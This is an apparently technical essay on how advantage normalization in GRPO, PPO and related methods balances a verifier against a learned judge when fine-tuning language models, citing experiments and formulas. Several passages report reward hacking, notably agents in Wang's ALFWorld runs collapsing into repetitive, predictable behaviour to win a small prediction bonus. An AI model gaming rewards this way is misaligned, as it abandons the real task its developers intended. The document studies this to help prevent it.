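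Discarding unanimous groups makes less sense with a critic, since their advantages aren't zero. At a success rate of 5 percent, the groups that remain after filtering have an average score of 0.149. If the critic keeps predicting 0.05, the remaining responses get an average advantage of about +0.1. If the critic trains only on those groups, it learns to predict 0.149, almost three times the true success rate. NVIDIA's example leaves this filter off.

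### Older remedies for uneven scales

Reinforcement learning had problems with uneven reward scales long before language models. Early PPO programs for simulated robots often divided rewards by a running standard deviation of the returns, the total rewards the agent collected over time. This let developers reuse settings across tasks with rewards of very different sizes.

Language-model libraries have similar options. OpenRLHF can standardize raw scores with a running mean and standard deviation, and its example PPO command does so. NVIDIA's example instead uses a fixed conversion from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1. The blog post *ppo norm* (2023) points out that normalizing rewards replaces each score $R$ with $wR + b$, and argues that a developer can get the same effect by adjusting other settings, such as the coefficient of the drift penalty. This holds when $w$ and $b$ are the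 same for every score. In a run with two graders, a shared $w$ leaves their ratio at 11 to 1, but a separate $w$ for each grader can change that ratio, which no shared setting can do.

PopArt provides such separate factors. Hessel and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, used it to train one agent on 57 Atari games whose scores differ enormously. For each task $k$, the program keeps a running mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the returns. The critic predicts a normalized value $n_k(x)$, and the program converts it back to the task's own units:

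$$V(x) = \sigma_k\, n_k(x) + \mu_k.$$

Whenever the running statistics change, PopArt adjusts the weights and bias of the critic's last layer so that $V(x)$ does not change for any input. Otherwise each change in $\sigma_k$ would make correct predictions wrong. The policy's advantage is $(R - V(x))/\sigma_k$, so the policy and the critic both learn on a normalized scale.

If we treat the verifier and the judge as two tasks, their standard deviations $\sigma_k$ over all prompts in the earlier example are 0.5 and about 0.068. After scaling by $\sigma_k$, a critic that misses the differences between prompts has an extra squared error of 0.36 for the verifier and 0.54 for the judge, instead of 0.09 and 0.0025. With an accurate critic, the typical advantages become 0.80 and 0.68. They still differ somewhat because $\sigma_k$ also includes differences between prompts, which the critic removes from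 the advantage.

PopArt doesn't divide by the spread of a single group, so it also avoids giving nearly equal scores full-sized advantages. If the scores in one group ran from 0.770 to 0.784, their typical advantage would be about 0.07, compared with 1 under GRPO. But an error of 0.1 in the critic's prediction would still make up 83 percent of group J's mass, because PopArt divides the error and the real differences by the same number. PopArt can reduce that share only by training the critic to make smaller errors on judged prompts.

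OpenRLHF's guide, which its developers present as the complete reference for reinforcement learning in the library, has no per-task option of this kind. The published examples don't test whether one is needed, because each trains on a single task. NVIDIA's example uses only mathematics problems, and Hugging Face's benchmark uses one reward model to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the model before PPO. PPO can therefore learn from graded scores when they are the only ones in the batch, since whitening then brings their typical advantage up to 1.

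## Can one divisor per batch or per task balance the graders?

PopArt gives each task its own divisor, but it needs a critic. Methods without a critic can also share a divisor among many groups, by replacing GRPO's per-group standard deviation with one calculated over the whole batch or over all groups from one task or grader. A shared divisor keeps the proportions between the groups that share it, so the balance between verifier and judge depends on whether they share one.

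### The group's mean with the batch's spread

The simplest change to GRPO keeps the group's mean $\mu_g$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_B$ of all scores in the batch:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_g}{\sigma_B}$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Dr. GRPO, recommend this formula for mathematical reasoning in *Part I*. Their method, Lite PPO, combines the formula with a loss that weights every token equally. Hugging Face's TRL library offers the same scaling as the setting `scale_rewards="batch"`.

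In a batch with equal numbers of groups like V and J, the variance of all scores is the average variance within groups (0.126) plus the variance of the group means (0.018), so $\sigma_B$ is 0.38. The typical advantage is then 1.32 for the verifier and 0.12 for the judge. The ratio is still 11 to 1, and the judge has less than 1 percent of the advantage mass, the same as without division.

The divisor does change the size of the judge's advantages over time. Once the model solves 99 percent of the verified problems, $\sigma_B$ falls to 0.13 and the judge's typical advantage rises to 0.34, even if the judge's scores have not changed. The judge's share of the mass also grows, to about a fifth, but only because the verifier's scores now vary less. Mean-only advantages would give the judge the same share.

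*Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral, uses a close variant. The training program subtracts each group's mean, then normalizes the resulting advantages within a minibatch, the set of responses used for one optimizer step. If a minibatch contains whole groups, its advantages already average zero, so normalizing only divides them. In the example, the divisor is then 0.355, the same as for a whitened PPO batch with an accurate critic. The divisor depends on which groups are in the minibatch. In a minibatch with only judge groups, the judge's typical advantage would be 1, so a developer could give each grader its own divisor by never mixing graders in a minibatch.

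A batch divisor also allows larger individual advantages than GRPO. If a batch has only verified problems and the model solves 99 percent of them, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.1. A single failure in a group of eight is 0.875 below its group's mean and gets an advantage of −8.8, compared with −2.65 under GRPO.

### Experiments with batch scaling

Liu and colleagues compared the two divisors on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, two open models without instruction training. They trained the models on either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems, sampled eight responses per prompt and used the group's mean as the baseline with both divisors. The accuracy curves on six mathematics tests were better with the batch's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates.

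The advantages are indeed smaller on average, because $\sigma_B$ includes differences between prompts as well as within them. But if the runs used Adam, as most do, a uniform reduction would have had little effect. The batch divisor also removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to very easy and very hard prompts, which may explain more of the gain.

Another test used the batch's mean as the baseline and compared runs with and without division by the batch's standard deviation. On easy problems, the model soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation fell and dividing by it made training unstable. On hard problems, the division made little difference. A shared divisor therefore does not protect against instability when scores across the whole batch become similar.

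They also report that group normalization worked well at every reward scale they tried, while normalizing with the batch's mean and standard deviation gave steadier improvement at a large scale. The formulas don't predict that scale would matter for batch normalization, because a factor that multiplies every reward in the batch cancels out, just as it does within a group under GRPO. The difference may come from chance variation between runs or from some other part of the training program. A change in the judge's scale alone would not cancel, but the runs used only a mathematics verifier, so they could not test that.

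The Magistral paper compares minibatch normalization, group normalization and no normalization. It reports no significant difference in test performance or in how quickly responses grew longer, and adopts minibatch normalization. The graders were programs that checked mathematics and code. A correct answer earned 0.9 points and correct formatting 0.1, with adjustments of at most 0.1 for language and length. Because the rewards for both subjects had similar scales, the comparison gives little evidence about how normalization would balance a verifier and a judge.

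*Magistral* also tried a graded score for code, the share of tests passed, in place of all-or-nothing credit. With a 24-billion-parameter model, this cut discarded data to a third, but after 250 steps the model scored 2 percent lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The paper suggests that partial credit may reward incorrect programs.

### Using the batch's mean as well

REINFORCE++, another method without a critic, takes both statistics from the batch in its plain form:

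$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

This method works even with one response per prompt. According to Liu and colleagues, its developers argue that optimizing too much within a single prompt can encourage reward hacking and hinder generalization, especially when the responses are similar.

The batch mean for groups V and J is 0.635. Correct answers in V get an advantage of +0.96 and wrong ones −1.67, while the answers in J get between +0.17 and +0.54. Even the answer the judge scored lowest has a positive advantage, as it would in PPO with an untrained critic. A critic can learn that judged prompts have higher average scores, but with a batch mean the offset remains as long as the two graders' averages differ.

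Using the mean of a large batch as the baseline does not, on average, teach the model to repeat bad answers to judged prompts. The mean hardly depends on any single response, so subtracting it does not bias the update. Raising the probability of the eight sampled answers lowers the probability of answers that the model could have given instead. Some of those answers appear in other samples and get the same push. Over many samples these pushes cancel, leaving only the effect of the differences in score.

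They don't cancel within a single batch, so the offset adds noise. The average squared distance from the baseline in group J is the group's variance plus the squared offset, or 0.0021 + 0.0182, which is almost ten times what it would be if the baseline were the group's own mean. If the responses' gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, training needs almost ten times as many judged responses to estimate the update equally well. For group V, the same offset adds only 7 percent. The judge's share of the mass rises from 0.8 to 7 percent, but nine-tenths of that 7 percent comes from the offset and contains no information about which answer is better.

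The cancellation is also exact only on the first step after sampling. On later steps, the cut-off on probability ratios depends on the sign of the advantage, so making every advantage positive can affect the average update. In *GoLongRL*, a study of training on long documents, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) warn that mixing a task's average into the baseline could make nearly every advantage positive on easy prompts, so they keep the group's mean and share only the divisor. A variant of REINFORCE++ does the same.

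### One divisor for each grader

To balance the graders, the divisor has to differ between them. Lv and colleagues calculate it for each task $k$ from the spreads $\sigma_g$ of that task's $N_k$ groups in the batch:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu_g}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{g\in k}\sigma_g^2}$$

Applied to a verifier and a judge as two tasks, this gives each grader a share of the mass equal to its share of the episodes. A group's mass is $G\sigma_g^2/\sigma_k^2$, and adding up the grader's groups gives

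$$\sum_{g\in k}\frac{G\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_k^2} = \frac{G\,N_k\,\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2} = G\,N_k.$$

Suppose a batch has two groups like V and two judge groups, one with group J's spread of 0.046 and one with twice that spread, 0.092. The judge's divisor is about 0.073 and the verifier's is 0.5. The typical advantages are:

| Divisor | Judge, spread 0.046 | Judge, spread 0.092 | Verifier | Judge's share of the mass |
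|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.50 | 2% |
| One per group (GRPO) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| One per batch, from the advantages | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1.40 | 2% |
| One per grader | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 50% |

Only the last row balances the graders and keeps the 1 to 2 ratio between the judge's groups. The judge's scale also cancels out, so if the judge marked out of 100, its divisor would be 7.3 and its advantages would be the same.

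Unlike GRPO, this method also compensates for silent groups. They reduce $\sigma_k$, so the grader's other groups get larger advantages. If a verifier grades half of the episodes, in groups of eight with a success rate of 5 percent, and a judge that never ties grades the rest, the verifier has a quarter of the mass under GRPO. It has half when it gets its own divisor, which is about 0.20. This divisor raises the advantage of a lone correct answer from 2.65 to 4.3.

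The correction becomes extreme when successes are very rare. At a success rate of 1 percent, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 9.4, and all of the verifier's mass falls in about 8 percent of its groups. The verifier has half of the total mass on average over many batches, but a batch with no successes has no verifier signal for any divisor to enlarge.

### Estimating the divisor

The task divisor is unreliable when a batch contains few groups from that task. Of the 22,965 training prompts in GoLongRL, only 120 are for summaries, so a batch of 128 prompts averages 0.7 summary prompts. When a batch contains exactly one, the task divisor is that group's spread, and the formula becomes ordinary GRPO.

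Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OneThinker*, a project to train one model on many image and video tasks, use a moving average instead. For each task, their method EMA-GRPO tracks the average reward $m_1$ and the average squared reward $m_2$, and calculates the divisor as

$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{m_2 - m_1^2}.$$

At every step, the old averages get 99 percent of the weight and the current batch gets 1 percent. This smooths out the randomness of small samples, but the averages take about 69 steps to move halfway to a new level. If the spread of a judge's scores falls quickly, its divisor stays too large for a while, which makes its advantages too small. Early in training, before the averages have settled, Feng and colleagues also limit advantages to between −5 and 5.

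Their divisor also differs from GoLongRL's because it is computed over all of a task's rewards. It therefore includes the differences between prompts, even though subtracting the group's mean removes those differences from the advantages. PopArt's divisor has the same property. Suppose half of a verifier's problems have a success rate of 5 percent and the other half 95 percent. The overall standard deviation is 0.5, but the typical spread within groups of eight is only 0.20. The verifier has about a sixth of the mass it would have with GoLongRL's divisor. The method thus reduces the weight of a grader whose prompts are mostly very easy or very hard.

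AgentRL, a framework for training agents on several tasks, normalizes advantages separately for each task after calculating them. According to *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it takes the advantages of all tokens from one task, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each task's squared token advantages then add up to its number of tokens. If one task's responses are ten times as long as another's, each of them has ten times as much weight, unless the loss corrects for length.

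Subtracting the mean over tokens also shifts the balance between correct and wrong answers. Suppose half of the answers are correct with 500 tokens each, and half are wrong with 1,500 tokens each. If their advantages are 1 and −1, the mean over tokens is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. After normalization, each token in a correct answer gets 1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The totals over tokens cancel, but each token in the shorter, correct answers now has more weight than a token in the wrong ones.

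### Fixed divisors and ranks

A developer could instead measure each grader's typical group spread on the original model's responses and use it as the divisor throughout training. The objective would then be fixed as the sum of each grader's average score divided by its original spread. The balance could still drift, since the judge's share of the mass would fall from half to a fifth if its spread halved while the verifier's stayed the same. That may be desirable if the answers have become equally good and the remaining differences in the judge's scores are mostly error, because a divisor that kept adapting would enlarge those differences again.

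Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, discard the sizes of score differences altogether. Their method, TACE, ranks the responses in each group and assigns advantages from a normal distribution:

$$A_i = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}_i - \tfrac12}{G}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a fraction into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution, and tied responses get the average of their values. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 1.53, compared with 2.65 under GRPO.

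Chen and colleagues prove that ranking gives different tasks the same distribution of advantages, but only for continuous scores in the large-sample limit. A 0/1 verifier produces many ties, and averaging over them reduces its mass. The eight distinct scores in group J have a mass of 6.8. In group V, correct answers get 0.77 and wrong ones −0.77, for a mass of 4.7. If only one of eight answers is correct, the verifier's mass is 2.7. Ranking therefore gives the judge more relative weight than GRPO does, and the advantages are the same whether adjacent scores differ by 0.001 or 0.1.

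### Experiments with task divisors

GoLongRL covers nine tasks with different scoring rules, including exact match, partial overlap with a list of correct items, and ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference. Some scores are binary and others graded, but programs calculate all of them. Lv and colleagues measured the average absolute advantage for each task. The variation in these averages across tasks (standard deviation divided by mean) was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO, 0.34 for GRPO and 0.18 with a divisor per task.

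The low figure for the task divisor is close to what the formula guarantees, because the divisor equalizes the average squared advantage across tasks. GRPO does this only for groups that aren't silent, so its tasks can still differ in how many silent groups they have. They can also differ in how lopsided their groups are, since the average absolute advantage under GRPO is 1.00 when four of eight answers are correct and 0.66 when only one is.

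These measurements came from a single pass over the data, so they describe only the inputs to training. Lv and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 8,000 of the prompts. Its average score on six long-document tests was 53.0 before training, 62.2 after GRPO and 63.0 after their full method. The full method scored 4.5 points higher than GRPO on CorpusQA, which requires combining many documents, and 2.0 points lower on MRCR, a retrieval test.

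The full method also reweights prompts by difficulty. It estimates the share $\hat p$ of responses that score above a threshold, multiplies positive advantages by $e^{0.5-\hat p}$ and divides negative ones by the same factor. On a hard prompt with $\hat p = 1/8$, this makes positive advantages 45 percent larger and negative ones 31 percent smaller in magnitude.

No run used the task divisor without this reweighting, so the gain of 0.8 points can't be credited to either part. Four runs with the same task divisor differed only in how the reweighting threshold was set. They averaged 61.3, 62.9, 63.0 and 61.5, and two of them did worse than GRPO. Since changing the threshold alone moved the average by up to 1.7 points, the experiment is weak evidence for the divisor.

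OneThinker provides a cleaner comparison and is the only one of these projects whose published reward design includes a learned judge. Programs score most of its tasks, such as locating objects or events and answering questions with a definite answer. A reward model, POLAR-7B, compares captions and open-ended answers with a reference. Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with three different divisors:

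| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Locating events in time | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Locating objects in images | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Locating objects in space and time | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Segmentation | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

EMA-GRPO scored highest on all six kinds of task, beating the better alternative by 1.0 to 5.2 points. However, the comparison has no separate results for captions or open-ended answers, so we can't tell whether the judged tasks gained or lost. It also includes only one result per method.

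A change in balance between tasks doesn't fully explain the improvement over Dr. GRPO. If some tasks gained a larger share of the update, others must have received a smaller one, yet all six results improved. Training on one task may also improve results on others. When Feng and colleagues removed the data on locating events in time, the tracking score fell from 73.0 to 67.2.

Another possible reason is the penalty for drifting from the original model, which has a fixed coefficient of 0.01. If a task's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25, EMA-GRPO's advantages are four times as large as Dr. GRPO's, so the penalty has a quarter as much weight relative to them. A run with Dr. GRPO and a correspondingly smaller penalty would separate this effect from that of the balance between tasks.

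The two projects also disagree about which tasks need help. Lv and colleagues say that graded scores vary more than binary ones and can dominate without normalization. Feng and colleagues say that sparse rewards, as in mathematics, dominate while graded scores with a small range count for too little. For scores between 0 and 1, $r^2$ is never larger than $r$, so with an average score of $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mu^2 \le \mu-\mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu).$$

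The right-hand side is the variance of a binary score with the same average. A graded score can therefore vary more than a binary one only if their averages differ, for example because the model almost always or almost never solves the binary task. This may apply to GoLongRL, where the 4-billion-parameter model solved about 31 percent of the prompts every time and never solved 11 percent. Some of OneThinker's graded rewards can also exceed 1, because they add several measures. A developer has to measure each grader's spread within groups, since the type of grader doesn't determine which one will dominate.

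### Giving an unreliable judge the same weight

Using one divisor per grader reduces the influence of a judge's error in groups where the answers are equally good. Suppose this is true of half of a judge's groups, and in the other half the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.12. The judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.02 in every group. Error then accounts for about 51 percent of the judge's mass under GRPO, which gives both kinds of group equal weight, and about 5 percent with one divisor for all of the judge's groups.

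If the judge is unreliable in every group, giving it its own divisor is worse than not dividing. Suppose real differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 in every group and errors 0.10, so error accounts for 80 percent of the judge's mass. In a batch with an equal number of groups like V, the judge has about 5 percent of the combined mass without division and half of it with its own divisor. The judge's errors then make up 40 percent of all the advantage mass in the batch. With its own divisor, a judge that assigned scores at random would get the same total weight as a perfect verifier.

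The result also depends on how the developer groups the data. Suppose one judge grades equal numbers of chat answers and summaries, with a typical spread of 0.10 for chat and 0.03 for summaries. With one divisor for the judge, chat has 11 times as much mass as summaries. With a separate divisor for each task, they have the same mass, even if the judge grades one task better than the other.

A developer who does not want equal weight per episode can add a factor $w_k$ for each grader:

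$$A_i = w_k\,\frac{r_i-\mu_g}{\sigma_k}$$

With GoLongRL's divisor, grader $k$'s share of the mass is then proportional to $N_k w_k^2$. If the verifier and the judge grade equally many groups, a factor of 1 for the verifier and 0.5 for the judge gives the judge 20 percent of the mass, whatever scale it uses. The developer could check how much the judge's scores change when a response is reworded, and lower the judge's factor if most of the spread in its scores turns out to be error.

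## What if a verifier and a judge score the same response?

One divisor per grader balances a verifier and a judge that score different responses. Developers also often let both score the same response and add up the results. On a mathematics problem, for example, a verifier checks the final answer and a judge rates the explanation. If $v_i$ is the verdict on response $i$ and $j_i$ the judge's score, a typical reward is

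$$R_i = v_i + \lambda j_i, \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

If the judge scores from 0 to 1, it can change the reward by at most 0.1, so it can never give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. Under GRPO, however, this limit on the reward doesn't always limit the judge's effect on the advantage.

### How the coefficient cancels

Suppose the verifier marks four of eight answers correct. The judge scores the correct answers 0.70, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.84 and the wrong ones 0.72, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.82. These are group J's scores, arranged so that correct and wrong answers have the same average. The total rewards have a spread of 0.5, and almost all of it comes from the verdicts. GRPO gives the correct answers advantages between 0.986 and 1.014, and the judge accounts for less than 0.01 percent of the group's advantage mass.

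Now suppose the verifier gives all eight answers the same verdict $c$. Then

$$R_i - \bar R = (c + \lambda j_i) - (c + \lambda \bar j) = \lambda\,(j_i - \bar j),$$

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(j_i - \bar j)}{\lambda\,\sigma_j} = \frac{j_i - \bar j}{\sigma_j}.$$

If all eight answers are wrong, normalization cancels the coefficient. The answer the judge rates highest gets an advantage of 1.53, the same as it would with no verifier or with a coefficient of 0.01. Training therefore reinforces that wrong answer more strongly than any correct answer in the mixed group.

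Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage in the unanimous group stays at $\lambda(j_i - \bar j)$. The answer the judge scores highest in that group gets 0.007, compared with about 0.5 for a correct answer in the mixed group, and halving $\lambda$ halves the judge's effect on the advantage.

The constant $\varepsilon$ in GRPO's divisor prevents the cancellation only when $\lambda\sigma_j$ is about as small as $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the unanimous group keeps 96 percent of its mass at a coefficient of 0.1, but only 10 percent at 0.001.

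Both cases follow from the variance of a sum. As Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*, the variance by which GRPO normalizes a summed reward is the sum of all covariances between its parts. For a verdict and a judge score, this gives

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_v^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_j^2 + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(v, j).$$

In a mixed group, $\sigma_v^2$ is far larger than the other terms, and the covariance matters little if $\lambda$ is small. For example, if the judge scored correct answers 0.1 higher on average, the gap between correct and wrong answers would grow from 1 to 1.01, and normalization would remove almost all of that increase. When a group is unanimous, $\sigma_v^2$ and the covariance are both zero, so only the judge's term remains.

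Groups that would be silent with a verifier alone therefore become the judge's groups, and its share of the batch depends on how many there are. The table assumes groups of eight and judge scores that are unrelated to the verdicts and as spread out as in group J:

| Success probability | Unanimous groups | Judge's share, GRPO | Judge's share, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
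| 0.05 | 66% | 66% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 92% | 0.24% |

On hard problems, a judge with a coefficient of 0.1 has most of the mass. Its share is just as high on very easy problems, where it ranks answers that are all correct. If problem difficulties were distributed as in Big-Math, the judge would have about 44 percent of the mass overall.

Dynamic sampling can change this share abruptly. A filter that discards groups with identical total rewards keeps almost every unanimous group, because the judge's scores make the totals differ. If the filter compares only the verdicts, it discards every unanimous group and leaves the judge with almost no mass.

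### The dark-room experiments

Wang (2026) tested this cancellation in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a preprint by a single independent researcher. The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a household task. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program gave the prediction a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward at each step was the change in that score,

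$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}).$$

Over an episode these changes add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is at most 0.1 points, or 1 percent of the reward for success, which looks harmless by the usual standards for such bonuses.

The training program calculated the mean and standard deviation over all steps of the four episodes in a group, up to 200 values, rather than over the four episode totals. With 200 values, a single advantage can reach about 14, compared with 2.65 in a group of eight. In groups where every episode failed, Wang measured advantages as large as 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 for coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, so a tenfold change in the coefficient had no visible effect on their size.

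The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the last six validation rounds of 32 episodes each:

| Advantage method | With prediction reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, coefficient 0.01 | 1.0 | 49.5 |
| GRPO, coefficient 0.03 | 0.0 | 49.5 |
| GRPO, coefficient 0.1 | 1.0 | 49.5 |
| GRPO, all-fail groups discarded | 39.6 | – |
| Mean-only | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| RLOO | 40.6 | 44.8 |
| REINFORCE++, whitened over the batch | 48.4 | 55.2 |
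| PPO with a critic | 37.5 | – |

On ALFWorld, GRPO collapsed in every run that kept this reward and the division throughout and did not discard all-fail groups. These runs included a second seed at a coefficient of 0.1, models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and groups of 8 and 16 episodes. Discarding the all-fail groups prevented the collapse, but success stayed about 10 points below the run without the reward. The collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly but solved no tasks. In a replay, a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time.

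The collapse reinforces itself because an agent that settles into predictable behaviour succeeds less often, so more groups contain only failures and the prediction reward controls more of the update. In two runs that logged the share of all-fail groups, it rose to 100 percent. When Wang switched a collapsed run to mean-only advantages, it stayed at zero success for another 50 steps because there were no successes to reinforce.

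Removing only the division, from the start of training, prevented the collapse. The matching run without the prediction reward did just as well, so the improvement came from the change in normalization rather than the reward. RLOO, PPO and REINFORCE++ also avoided collapse. REINFORCE++ divides by a standard deviation, but the whole batch shares it, so the coefficient still limits the prediction reward as long as some episodes in the batch succeed. GiGPO, which forms groups step by step and divides within them, ended at zero.

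These comparisons can show whether a run collapsed, but they are weak evidence about smaller differences. RLOO and mean-only advantages should differ only by a constant factor, yet their runs without the prediction reward ended 7.8 points apart. Most methods had one seed, and the PPO run had no counterpart without the prediction reward. All runs used one model family and one agent framework.

The coefficient sweep alone also doesn't prove that the prediction reward caused the collapse. The agents lost 0.1 points for each invalid action, and if that penalty had dominated the spread, changing the coefficient would also have made no difference. But the runs without the prediction reward had the same penalty and the same division, and none of them collapsed.

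Unlike a verdict-plus-judge reward, the experiment's reward used a fixed rule to score the predictions. The agent could also earn the reward by making its surroundings easier to predict. To separate these effects, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4 percent but did not collapse. By analogy, a judge's random errors in unanimous groups would slow learning, while a preference that the model can satisfy without solving the task, such as one for confident wording, could do more lasting damage.

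A small bonus can dominate the advantages even when the main scores in a group aren't identical, as long as they vary less than the bonus does. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the main reward was a graded match between 0 and 1, so groups rarely tied exactly. With a small product catalogue, the prediction reward still cut success from 60.4 to 1.0 percent under GRPO, and mean-only advantages brought it back to 59.4 percent.

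### Normalizing each score before adding

Another way to preserve the coefficient is to normalize the verdict and the judge's score separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), a team at NVIDIA, propose this in *GDPO*. For each response, the method computes

$$A_i = w_v\,\frac{v_i - \bar v}{\sigma_v} + w_j\,\frac{j_i - \bar j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $w_v$ and $w_j$ are the developer's weights. It then whitens these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more kinds of reward doesn't make the updates larger.

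Liu and colleagues' simplest example has two responses and two binary rewards. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second response earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases, while GDPO gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information, since satisfying two requirements should count for more than satisfying one.

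For the verifier and the judge, with weights of 1 and 0.1, the advantages before whitening are:

| Response | Mean-only | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group: correct, judge 0.84 | 0.507 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Mixed group: correct, judge 0.70 | 0.493 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Mixed group: wrong, judge 0.82 | −0.495 | −0.99 | −0.89 |
| Mixed group: wrong, judge 0.72 | −0.505 | −1.01 | −1.11 |
| All wrong, judge 0.84 | 0.007 | 1.53 | 0.15 |
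| All wrong, judge 0.70 | −0.007 | −1.53 | −0.15 |

Under GDPO the judge has the same small influence in both groups. It has 1 percent of the mass in the mixed group, and the unanimous group's total mass is about 1 percent of the mixed group's. Over a batch, the judge's share is 1 percent at a success probability of 0.5, 3 percent at 0.05 and 11 percent at 0.01. Whitening doesn't affect these shares. But if every group in a batch is unanimous, whitening divides by 0.1, and the coefficient cancels again.

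GDPO still divides by the spread of the judge's scores, so nearly equal scores count as much as clearly different ones. Wang tested a variant that normalized the prediction reward separately and limited its contribution to the coefficient. Neither of two runs collapsed, but on a final test of 140 games they solved 27.9 and 32.1 percent, compared with 42.9 and 40.7 percent for runs without the prediction reward. The 95 percent intervals overlap, so the loss is uncertain. In groups where every attempt failed, the prediction reward's advantages were smaller in the first separately normalized run (about 0.07) than in the healthy mean-only run (about 0.10). Wang's explanation is that separate normalization keeps the reward's push the same size even when the differences in reward almost vanish.

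In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs per method:

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

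The middle row is a reason to check the reward scales before dropping the division. Liu and colleagues suspect unstable training, but the difference in scale could also explain the result. Correctness has six times the range of format, so mean-only advantages give format little weight. When all responses in a group are equally correct, GRPO scales their differences in format up to full size, which may be how its models learned the format at all. Canceling the scale gives an unreliable judge too much weight, but it can also keep a useful reward with a small scale from having too little effect.

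They also trained three models on mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a competition for school students, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4 percent accuracy with GDPO and 23.1 percent with GRPO. For the two larger models, accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher with GDPO. On easier tests, the two methods were often within a percentage point of each other.

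All of these scores came from programs. *Two is better than one* by Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) applies GDPO's normalization to two graded scores, the model's confidence in its own text and the agreement among its sampled answers. When they added the scores before normalizing them, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the gradient, and accuracy fell. Adding first gives more weight to the score with the larger spread, whether or not that score is more reliable.

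### Dividing by correlations

Hu and colleagues keep the summed reward and change only the divisor. They replace each covariance in GRPO's variance with the corresponding correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. When both the verdict and the judge's score vary within a group, this gives

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. If they agree perfectly the divisor is 2, and if they are unrelated it is about 1.41. The idea is that two scores that rise and fall together partly repeat the same information, so their sum should count for less.

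When the verifier gives every response in a group the same score, that score drops out of the calculation and only the judge's score remains. Its correlation with itself is 1, so the divisor is also 1. The advantage is $\lambda(j_i - \bar j)$, as in Dr. GRPO, and the judge keeps the weight set by $\lambda$. Responses within a group are ranked the same as under GRPO because they share a divisor. Only the weight of one group relative to another changes.

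The formula is unstable when the scores conflict. If the judge gives 0 to every correct answer and 1 to every wrong one, $\rho$ is −1 and only $\varepsilon$ remains in the divisor. With a coefficient of 0.1, the total rewards of correct and wrong answers still differ by 0.9, so the advantages would be very large. A near-perfect conflict is rare in large groups but can arise by chance in small ones.

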